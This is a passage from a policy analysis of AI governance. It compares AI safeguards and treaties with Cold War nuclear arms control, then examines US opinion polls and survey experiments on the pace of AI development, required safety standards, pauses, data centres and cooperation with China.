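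The comparison with missile defence is weakest for the most common AI safeguards. SDI was supposed to stop another country's weapons, while an off switch or a safety test guards against failures in a country's own systems. A closer nuclear comparison is the coded lock that the United States began fitting to its warheads in the 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. These locks did not weaken a rival's deterrent, so no one had to give them up to get a treaty. Deploying SDI would have broken the ABM Treaty, but a country could install off switches and also sign a cap on AI development.

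Cyber defence and the belief that a country's best protection is to keep its lead in AI are closer to SDI. Reagan could not ban anti-satellite weapons and keep SDI, because the director of the Los Alamos laboratory and others could scarcely tell the two technologies apart. A treaty against AI models that can break into software would raise the same difficulty. A government that relied on such models for defence would have a reason to reject the treaty, even if it did not want to attack anyone.

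AI systems are also harder to count than missiles or radars. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a radar the size of a large building, but it cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing. The 1946 plan is a more useful model here than the ABM Treaty. Barnard and colleagues faced a technology whose peaceful and military uses looked alike, and they proposed to control the scarce material that both uses need, so that inspectors would not have to judge anyone's purpose. Governments could control advanced chips in the way the plan proposed to control uranium. CyberScoop, a trade publication, observes that data and algorithms are essentially impossible to control, while only a handful of companies make the necessary processors. However, the atomic industry barely existed in 1946, whereas companies already own very large numbers of AI chips. A rule based on chips would also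 need constant revision as algorithms improve, as the consultants expected for denaturing.

The US government paid for Safeguard and SDI, so Congress could close Safeguard and Clinton could cut SDI through the budget. AI companies are privately owned and have customers and investors, so a government that wanted to honour a treaty would first have to pass and enforce a law restricting some of its most valuable firms. Those firms would have far more money at stake in opposing limits than any missile contractor had. But a country can also use its own laws to limit some AI development without a treaty, whereas US law could not limit Soviet missiles.

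Better treaty design is worth having, but it would not have been enough to save the Baruch Plan if Stalin was determined to have a bomb. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, too conveniently attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends designing AI agreements that make this easier. Broad support was not enough either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for international control can win such support, and the Baruch Plan had it in the American press and in the UN commission, lacking it only in Moscow.

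The paper *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* is more discouraging. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. The cases here support this. In 1972 the superpowers gave up defences they thought ineffective and went on relying on their missiles, and in 1987 they scrapped one class of missile and kept others. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that arms control requires governments to both want a limit and be able to carry it out, and that they weigh a weapon's military value against its horrors and its dangers to stability. On this record, governments are more likely to agree to limit a particular use of AI that they can do without than to limit the most capable systems in general. They might act differently if they came to believe that those systems endangered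 their owners as much as anyone else, which no government believed about its own missile defences.

The Reykjavik summit applies to AI more easily than the other cases because its outcome did not depend on counting missiles or on who built them. SDI had produced almost nothing by 1986, yet two leaders gave up an agreement over what it might become. An AI safeguard that does not yet exist could have a similar effect if officials came to believe that a limit would threaten the research, or that it would be unnecessary once the research succeeded. The first belief is plausible for a pause, which might also halt safety work, but much less so for a rule that exempts that work. The second belief depends on how people respond to the promise of a technical solution.

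## Polls that ask about AI proposals one at a time

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few want it to stop. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 adults a week earlier, most wanted development to slow down, very few wanted it to stop completely, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

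Neither poll shows which policy would satisfy people who think AI is moving too fast. Some may want a law, others may want companies to restrain themselves, and others may not have considered a remedy. Support for particular proposals ranges from 86% for requiring companies to meet independent safety standards to 30% for halting work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

### The pace of development

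AP-NORC's 64% is close to what other pollsters found earlier in 2026. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a January poll of registered voters, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll of adults. The Economist and YouGov asked about the pace at least twice in the spring. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and a later YouGov release (2026) report the results.

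| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February, adults | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | Published by 14 May | 71% | not reported | not reported |
| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
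| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 64% | about 25% | 8% |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures deserve the most weight because both organisations recruit their panels at random. Between the two surveys, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace, yet the figures differ by one point. This does not show that the events had no effect on opinion, because the surveys may be measuring slightly different things. In Pew's survey 16% were not sure, whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's survey chose one of its three answers. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% said "too quickly".

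Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked what American AI companies should do and offered four options. 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The 30% is compatible with CBS's finding that very few people want AI stopped completely, because Quinnipiac's option was temporary and applied only to powerful systems.

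### Voluntary safeguards

Americans doubt that AI companies will manage the technology responsibly on their own. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. A 2026 survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks, so it is a weaker guide to opinion of the companies that build it.

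That distrust does not lead everyone to prefer government. In December 2025 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because the question split government into three options, which together drew 61%. Women and younger voters leaned towards self-regulation, even though both groups were more likely than average to want AI developed carefully. Voters can evidently want a slower pace without wanting Congress to impose it.

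One reason may be that people also doubt the government's competence. In the January Fox poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has barely changed since 2023. CBS respondents in September wanted companies and government to share the responsibility.

The most popular goal in these polls, keeping AI under human control, could be pursued through any of the five kinds of proposal. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure this. A developer might build a better off switch, Congress might pass a testing law, and two governments might sign a treaty.

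### Defensive technology

Americans rate hacking by AI as the highest risk, and defensive technology is supposed to address it. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 9 and 13 October 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs, 54% for greater economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. Quinnipiac found a similar emphasis on misuse, with 52% more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% more worried about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

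Fear of hacking is as much a reason to support a law that keeps hacking tools off the market as it is to support stronger cyber defences. None of these questions asked people to choose a remedy, or whether they would pay for a defence described to them. Support for such a defence would probably depend on how well it worked, as support for SDI did. People might strongly support AI that repairs every software flaw, but support AI that repairs most of them less strongly.

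### Safeguards required by law

Required safeguards have the most support of any proposal in this section. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, 86% were in favour and 9% were against. In the same poll, 91% thought it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" makes the question look more demanding than it was. In the same poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most respondents already wanted what the question presented as a drawback. At least 63% of the sample, or nearly three-quarters of those who supported the standards, must have both supported them and wanted slower development. The question therefore shows very broad approval of safety standards, but not what people would give up to get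 them. Asking about higher prices or less capable products would have tested that better.

Several pollsters have asked more generally whether the government regulates AI enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little. In the ABC poll in October, two-thirds gave a similar answer, while 22% thought the government was doing about the right amount. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who said the government was not doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Quinnipiac's figures may be higher because it offered only yes or no as answers.

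In a Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Most also put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation.

A respondent asked about "regulation", however, may be thinking of fake videos, children's chatbots or job losses, none of which a safety test for advanced models would address. Opinion on the government's priorities is also more evenly divided than these figures suggest. In a CBS News (2025) poll of 17–19 December 2025, 45% said the Trump administration focused too much on promoting AI development, 43% said it focused the right amount and 12% said not enough. A small majority therefore did not think the administration was promoting AI too much, at a time when most voters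 wanted a careful approach.

### Pauses and bans

Quinnipiac's poll found minority support for a conditional pause, but most voters in another poll opposed building superintelligent AI. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026, and 58% opposed companies building it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the firm defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 61% believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

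The gap between 30% and 58% has several possible explanations. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to slow down instead of stopping, and many who disliked both the current pace and a halt took that option. Bryson Gillette's respondents were judging one type of system, which they had just heard described as better than people at persuasion. It may also be easier to oppose a product that nobody can yet buy than to oppose "powerful AI systems", a phrase that might cover the AI on a respondent's phone.

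The 58% figure does not measure support for a ban either. People can oppose something companies do without wanting it made illegal, and someone who objects to companies building superintelligence might accept a government project. Some opponents may also be resigned to superintelligence being built. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed Americans in 2025, a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards.

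Limits on building data centres are the only AI limits that many Americans have encountered in their own towns. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new data centres anywhere in the United States, and 72% opposed one in their own community. The small difference suggests that not wanting to live near a data centre explains only part of the opposition. Stopping construction would restrict computing power and so act as a crude national cap on AI. But data centres also use land, water and electricity, so someone may oppose them because of power bills without having a view on AI safety. Many opponents may not see blocking data centres as a way to stop AI development, since a far smaller share of people told Quinnipiac that companies should stop developing powerful systems, even temporarily.

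### Agreements with other countries

Most Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement to limit AI. In a survey published by July 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements limiting AI development. Seventy-four per cent did not, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Four per cent trusted it a great deal.

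Unlike Pew's question about China, this one is about compliance with an agreement, which is *q* in the two-country model. The answers still do not estimate *q*, because a person who thinks China has a 40% chance of complying would presumably say that she does not trust it, even though signing might still be right. The question named the Communist Party rather than the Chinese government, which probably increased distrust, and it did not describe any inspections.

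People can want a treaty with a country they distrust, as Americans did with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. But none of the questions above asks whether the United States should hold back if China does. A counterpart to the nuclear freeze polls would ask whether the United States should stop building more powerful AI systems if China did the same, then repeat the question with inspections and again with China continuing to build. Comparing the answers would distinguish people who want a pause regardless of what China does from those who want one only if it is mutual. A poll that asks only whether AI companies should slow down counts both groups together.

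These results also come only from Americans. In countries where people trust their government more to regulate AI, they might judge a national safeguard law very differently.

### Wanting AI slower and wanting to lead

CBS's respondents wanted both slower development and a lead over China, which are compatible if the lead is large or China slows down too. People may also have different kinds of AI in mind. CBS found that Americans did not want to stop AI partly because they hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. A respondent could want rapid progress in drug discovery and cyber defence, but slower progress in chatbots or in machines that replace workers. Respondents could also want laboratories to move quickly but employers and schools to adopt the results slowly. The January Fox poll asked about the use of AI, not its development, and most voters thought its use was moving too fast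 as well.

Competition with China is a lower priority for many people. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about half of respondents in the AP-NORC poll called promoting innovation extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said this of competing with other countries like China. Similarly, 43% in Pew's June survey called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. The majority in CBS's poll who favored developing AI faster than China therefore includes people who do not feel strongly about it.

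Careful AI development conflicts with staying ahead of China if China will not slow down and the American lead is small. A few polls have made people consider something like this case, and most respondents have usually chosen caution. In the December Fox poll, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But the careful option did not say that the United States would fall behind, so respondents could choose it without agreeing to give up the American lead. A Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) also left out this tradeoff and did not mention China at all. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right, even if that delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes.

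*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), from the polling firm Change Research, reports that in April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter rules for AI, even if the country might lose its lead. This is the best evidence here that voters still prefer caution when faced with a real trade-off, although a possible loss is easier to accept than a certain one.

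Arguments about China change some minds. America's New Majority Project asked respondents which policies they preferred before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, a large increase, though two-thirds still did not choose this option. People who answer the same question twice can often guess what change the pollster expects, so the true effect may be smaller. The survey is also more than two years old.

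A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project found that only 15% of Americans were confident the United States would have the world's most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). This pessimism could support either side. It makes a US lead look more fragile and so more urgent to defend, but it also makes the benefits of taking risks look less likely.

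### Differences by party

In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was moving too fast, but the share was larger among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%). The ABC poll found a similar gap over regulation, with 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans saying the government does too little to regulate AI. The parties barely differed on the importance of keeping AI under human control. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to competing with other countries, while Democrats were more likely to give it to limiting environmental harm.

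The partisan gap may have grown recently. At the beginning of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, a 5-point gap, while AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in late September. Donald Trump had meanwhile rejected calls to slow down, and some Republicans may have followed his lead, as some Americans followed Reagan's after the Reykjavik summit. The evidence for a growing gap is weak because the two organisations use different panels and wording. In mid-September, CBS found that opinions of AI did not closely follow partisanship and were better predicted by people's expectations about jobs.

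Trump's position has not persuaded his whole party. In the ABC poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, but other Republicans split 49% to 50%. Trump has strongly supported data centres, but 58% of Republicans opposed a new one in their community.

### Differences by age

Polls differ on whether younger or older people are more cautious about AI. Older people were more cautious in the May 2025 Harris poll, in which 91% of baby boomers preferred slow development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, according to the Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). By September 2026, younger people were more cautious. Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with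 60% of those aged 60 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

Younger people seem to have become more worried about AI. The December Fox poll found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about it, up 7 points in two years. Among voters under 30, the increase was 13 points. Gallup reports that trust in businesses fell between 2025 and 2026, especially among people aged 18 to 29.

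However, question wording explains part of the disagreement. Fox News found opposite age patterns in two polls six weeks apart. In December 2025, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour careful *development* of AI, but in January 2026 they were less likely to say that the *use* of AI was moving too fast. Younger people use AI more, so they may be comfortable with the tools they have and uneasy about what comes next. A campaigner who cites young voters as being for or against restrictions should say which question those voters answered.

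### How firm the answers are

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer proposes, probably inflates support for popular-sounding measures such as guardrails, especially when the question gives no argument against them. But it cannot explain the results on pace, because "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" are equally easy answers. AP-NORC's respondents also did not approve of everything on its list. About eight in ten gave high importance to human control, while fewer than half gave it to competing with China, though both questions were asked in the same way.

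Respondents' lack of knowledge is a more serious problem. Only about 5% of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion on independent safety standards, but many more had probably never considered who would write the standards or what they would test. A screening question like the one Gallup used for the Safeguard missile defense system in 1969 would probably reveal a large group with no settled view on AI safety laws. These people answer sincerely, but a good opposing argument could change their answers.

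Concern about AI does not necessarily come from ignorance. CBS News (2026), reporting on a May survey of 2,064 adults, notes from earlier polls that younger people more often say they use AI and understand it well. If unfamiliarity caused concern, younger people should be clearly the least worried, but in the autumn polls they were not. This evidence is only suggestive, because young people also have more of their careers ahead of them and so more to lose from automation.

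Public concern about AI is moderately strong. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens that spring to pick words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", the most common answer, while 47% chose "concerned" and 38% chose "sceptical". In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but only 38% were very concerned. Calling AI urgent in a poll is also different from voting on it, since voters have to weigh it against prices, immigration and other issues.

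The best reply to all these doubts is that different polls get similar results. Fox News polls, which a Democratic and a Republican firm direct together, get much the same answer on pace as Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC, whether the sample comes from a voter file, a random panel or an opt-in panel. Majorities of both parties say that AI is moving too fast and that the government regulates it too little. No single sponsor's wording could produce this pattern. But the agreement is reassuring only about the questions the pollsters share, which are the vague ones about pace and regulation. The figures for a halt and for superintelligence each come from one question in one poll.

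Even high support in these polls may not lead to legislation. On Graham's scale for nuclear arms policy, Quinnipiac's 86% would be high enough to discourage most opponents. Yet in October 2026 Pointer reported that none of the measures before Congress was likely to advance soon. Nuclear policy may be a poor guide to AI, or voters may not care enough to punish inaction. They may also see nobody to reward for acting. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI.

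## Polls that make people choose between AI policies

Most American voters prefer binding safety requirements for AI companies to either a ban on more powerful systems or no regulation. The main evidence is an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June 2026, in which respondents compared these policies two at a time. None of the comparisons involved a promise by another country. In polls that do mention other countries, the public is much more evenly divided.

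### Safeguards, a ban and no regulation

The three policies were the legally required "regulatory guardrails", a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe, and "no regulation". Under "no regulation", companies that make AI models would face no requirements, and users would be solely responsible for illegal activity.

The first three rows of the table compare these policies. The rest give the survey's other forced choices between stricter and lighter approaches.

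| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrails | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
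| Formal review before wide release | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | Local data centres with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |
| Local data centres with AI guardrails | No new local data centres | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| No new local data centres | Local data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |

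In the first three results, guardrails beat the ban, and both beat no regulation. The toplines show no reduced sample for these questions, so the same people probably answered all three. If so, at least 44% of the sample chose guardrails both times, and at least 42% chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% for the ban as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

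Republicans agreed with this ranking. They preferred outlawing more powerful systems to leaving AI unregulated by 56% to 24%, and Democrats did so by 73% to 11%. But when the alternative was guardrails, only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

### Which part of a required safeguard people want

The 78% for guardrails could reflect support for the safety measures themselves or for the legal requirement, and two other pairings help to separate these. In the question about government review, the government would test advanced models under either option, and the options differed only in whether companies had to submit them. Most people wanted submission to be compulsory. In the choice between guardrails and a ban, both options were laws, but one required safety measures and the other stopped companies from building more powerful systems. Most people chose the safety measures.

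Given the choice, most voters therefore want the law to require safety engineering rather than halt progress. The survey did not ask them to choose between voluntary safeguards and a ban, which would have been the clearest domestic test of whether they prefer technical safeguards or enforceable limits. The "no regulation" option is a poor substitute for voluntary safeguards because it did not mention safety work by the companies.

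Half of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review, compared with 65% of all voters, although the institute warns that its smallest subgroups contain only about 200 to 400 people.

### Data centres with and without guardrails

Support for a ban on new local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI guardrails. The drop was similar in every political group: from 63% to 44% among Democrats, from 49% to 29% among Republicans and from 59% to 41% among independents.

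This nine-point lead was the narrowest for required safeguards in the survey, and only slightly larger than the margin of error for the gap between two answers, about eight points. The AI Policy Institute reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures come from a question where the only alternative was a data centre without AI rules. Respondents who wanted no data centre could only say they were not sure. When respondents could refuse a data centre, 54% of Republicans accepted it and Democrats split 44% to 44%.

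The local ban also drew much more support than the ban on more powerful AI when each was offered as an alternative to guardrails (38% compared with 21%). Guardrails on AI systems would not reduce a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills, which may explain why many opponents of data centres were not persuaded.

### How the wording helped the winning option

The published wording of the three main pairings doesn't support the AI Policy Institute's claim that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". The wording includes no argument against guardrails and doesn't mention cost, delay or competition from China. The description of guardrails names two frightening dangers they would address, bioweapons and AI that escapes human control, while the description of no regulation leaves out the benefits its supporters claim, such as faster drug discovery.

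Lighter regulation was more popular when the institute described it as a workable policy. Only 8% chose no regulation over guardrails, but 19% to 24% chose voluntary review, company-led standards, light-touch oversight or a focus on AI opportunity. Three of those four questions also began with an argument for each side. The stricter option still won by at least 38 points each time, so one-sided wording probably made the majority larger but did not create it.

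That majority might shrink further if the alternative were monitoring after release, which is a stronger alternative to required testing than a voluntary scheme that companies can ignore. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports a survey by an AI policy nonprofit in which 86% of respondents considered trust and verification important even if they slowed innovation. But when respondents had to choose how to protect children, they were split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster deployment with continued monitoring, according to Fathom.

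The order of the questions may also have mattered. If the institute asked them in the order it published them, respondents answered several questions about dangerous AI before they reached the main pairings. One asked whether they agreed with a statement that began by asserting "a serious risk of losing control of these systems". That order would have made the option of no regulation less attractive, but it is unclear whether guardrails or the ban would have benefited more.

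### Whether guardrails won by being in the middle

Guardrails may have won partly because they look like a compromise. Someone with no firm opinion can choose a moderate policy without deciding whether it would work. In the published order, the comparison between guardrails and the ban came last, after respondents had read about all three policies and could see which was in the middle.

This cannot easily explain the 78% to 8% result, because guardrails were then the stricter of the two options and respondents had not yet read about the ban. It more plausibly explains part of the 66% to 21% win over the ban. It also fits the answers to the survey's question about state laws. Half of respondents wanted states to regulate AI until Congress passes a law, while 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition and 16% would bar them from regulating. But people may simply have thought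 the intermediate arrangement was sensible.

A pollster could test this by first describing a permanent ban to a random half of the sample. The temporary ban would then look more moderate to that half. If they chose it over guardrails more often than the other half did, how extreme the ban looks beside the other options would explain part of the result.

The institute favours a middle course. TIME described it in 2024 as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, told the magazine that the public saw stopping AI as unrealistic and free rein for industry as risky, and wanted "some third way". An organisation with this view may well write an appealing description of a middle option. Publishing the full questionnaire at least lets readers check the wording.

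Fox News (2026), a pollster without that interest, found a similar priority among 1,002 registered voters interviewed in May. Of these, 80% wanted AI regulation to put the public interest first even if it slowed innovation, and 19% wanted it to promote innovation even if risks to the public increased. The poll varied the order of the two answers. The result is evidence that voters generally prefer caution, but not that they support a particular law.

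### The off switch and standards shared with allies

In the institute's survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, and 55% wanted the United States to work with other countries on shared safety standards. Respondents answered two separate questions, and at least 41% supported both, so the results don't show that people prefer a technical safeguard to international cooperation.

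The wording also makes the gap look larger than it probably is. The off switch question mentioned no drawbacks, whereas the one about shared standards included opponents' objections. Domestic safety proposals that also came with objections are a fairer comparison. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support, cybersecurity requirements for AI developers had 70%, and government testing for national security risks had 59%. Shared standards were 4 to 16 points less popular than these measures, a much smaller gap than 31 points.

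Agreement with a popular principle can easily be mistaken for support for a ban. On another agree-or-disagree item, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but only 21% chose the temporary ban over guardrails. At least 48% must have agreed with the statement and also chosen guardrails. They may have expected guardrails to provide the necessary control, or thought that companies should hold back without being legally required to. The ban was also broader than the statement, because it covered any system more powerful than today's, whether or not it was smarter than a human.

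### Choices that involve China

The institute's polls have asked about China for several years, but mostly about policies that do not need China's cooperation. TIME reported that in a late June 2024 survey of 1,040 Americans, 75% of respondents in each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach meant withholding tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters who cared mainly about national security also had a reason to choose it.

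Another question in the 2024 poll came closer to an international limit. Half of voters thought the United States should use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing requirements that prevent any country from building a powerful AI system. Another 23% wanted the United States to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. The first option sounds like a worldwide limit, but it relies on American power, so respondents did not have to decide whether they would trust a promise from China.

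The AI Policy Institute (2025) later asked which type of policy people preferred for keeping the US lead over China. Export controls and security requirements to slow China down were the choice of 45%, while 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation to speed America up, and 30% were not sure. In June 2026, 64% supported controls on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries, and 16% opposed them. Many Americans evidently support limits on AI when the limits apply to China and the United States can enforce them alone.

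Opinion is more divided when a limit might restrict the United States. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports on a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.

In the May Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulations with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently, a statistical tie. At least 29% of respondents must have wanted the country to act alone and also wanted regulation that put the public interest first. Balara reports that six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans favoured independence, a much larger partisan gap than on putting the public first. Coordinating regulations could mean as little as agreeing on common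 tests, so a cap on American development might have less support than coordination does.

Fathom's survey included a more direct question about giving up control. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that the public affairs firm Forbes Tate Partners questioned 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February. Several questions concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. With no drawback mentioned, 83% supported slowing its development until people understood the risks better. Support for international cooperation was lower, at 47%, and fell to 34% if it would require the United States to cede control.

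Fathom also asked people to choose between international coordination on AGI and full US control over its own AI development. Coordination was preferred by 49% and national control by 41%, and Republicans were the only group to prefer national control. The lead is too large to be sampling error alone, but it is small compared with the majorities for required safeguards.

The fall from 47% to 34% may overstate opposition to a mutual limit. The phrase "cede control" describes what the United States would lose but not what China would give up in return. Questions about SDI in the 1980s had a similar problem, and many people who supported limits on both superpowers opposed American concessions. But any treaty that limits American AI takes away some control, so the objection would probably come up in a real debate.

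### Who should run the most capable systems

Multinational bodies were more popular in a RAND survey than these results suggest. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) analysed answers given by 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025, weighted to match the adult population. They asked, as AI systems become more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?"

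Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships, but that majority excludes everyone who chose "none of the above". The two partnerships together can have had at most twice as many supporters as "none of the above", so the excluded group must be at least about a fifth of the sample.

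Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion. Some respondents may have meant it literally, because they trusted nobody on the list or did not want anyone to operate such systems. The list had no option for people who thought the most capable systems should not exist.

The preference for partnerships is surprising because many of the same people wanted the United States to dominate AI. On a ten-point scale, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher, including 37% who gave it a 10. The same proportion rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* interpreted the survey as "a resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win the competition.

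Sargent and colleagues used a statistical model to test how each attitude related to people's choices, holding constant their other attitudes, age, income and sex. Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring advanced AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about China was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but with no statistically significant difference in the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. These are correlations, so they do not show that making someone more concerned about China would change their choice.

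The two attitudes can coexist because a multinational partnership does not have to include China. Respondents may have imagined the United States leading a group of allies, which would fit both their desire for American leadership and their trust in a shared institution. The question was also about running AI systems, and a multinational laboratory could build more powerful ones as fast as any company. A vote for such a partnership is therefore weak evidence that a respondent would support a treaty restricting AI development.

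### A direct choice between technology and a treaty

None of these polls makes people choose between an international limit and safety research or defensive technology. Fathom's either-or question offers international coordination or American control. A government could use American control to make AI safer or just to build it faster. The AI Policy Institute's main pairings offer a safeguard or an alternative that is either a domestic ban or no regulation.

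Pollsters could ask directly whether the United States should rely mainly on better safety engineering and cyber defences, or on an agreement with China that neither country will build more powerful systems. They would have to specify whether inspectors could check compliance and whether the country could do both. If people wanted both, pollsters could ask which they would give up if China demanded it, as pollsters did with SDI. Without that follow-up, a majority for the technology might only mean that people expected to get the agreement as well.

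## Survey experiments on what changes support

A poll can show that people who fear AI also want rules for it, but not that the fear made them want the rules. Survey experiments come closer to showing what causes support. Researchers randomly assign respondents to see different information or different policies, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from what respondents saw.

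In experiments on AI policy, people favour rules that put safety first and care much less about whether those rules are national or international. They also become more willing to build an autonomous weapon when rivals are building one. None of these experiments tests whether the prospect of better AI safety engineering lowers support for limits, so the evidence on that substitution effect is indirect.

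### One pair of policies, taken apart

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of proposals such as this one.

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the rules | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops them | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where they apply | National level | International level |

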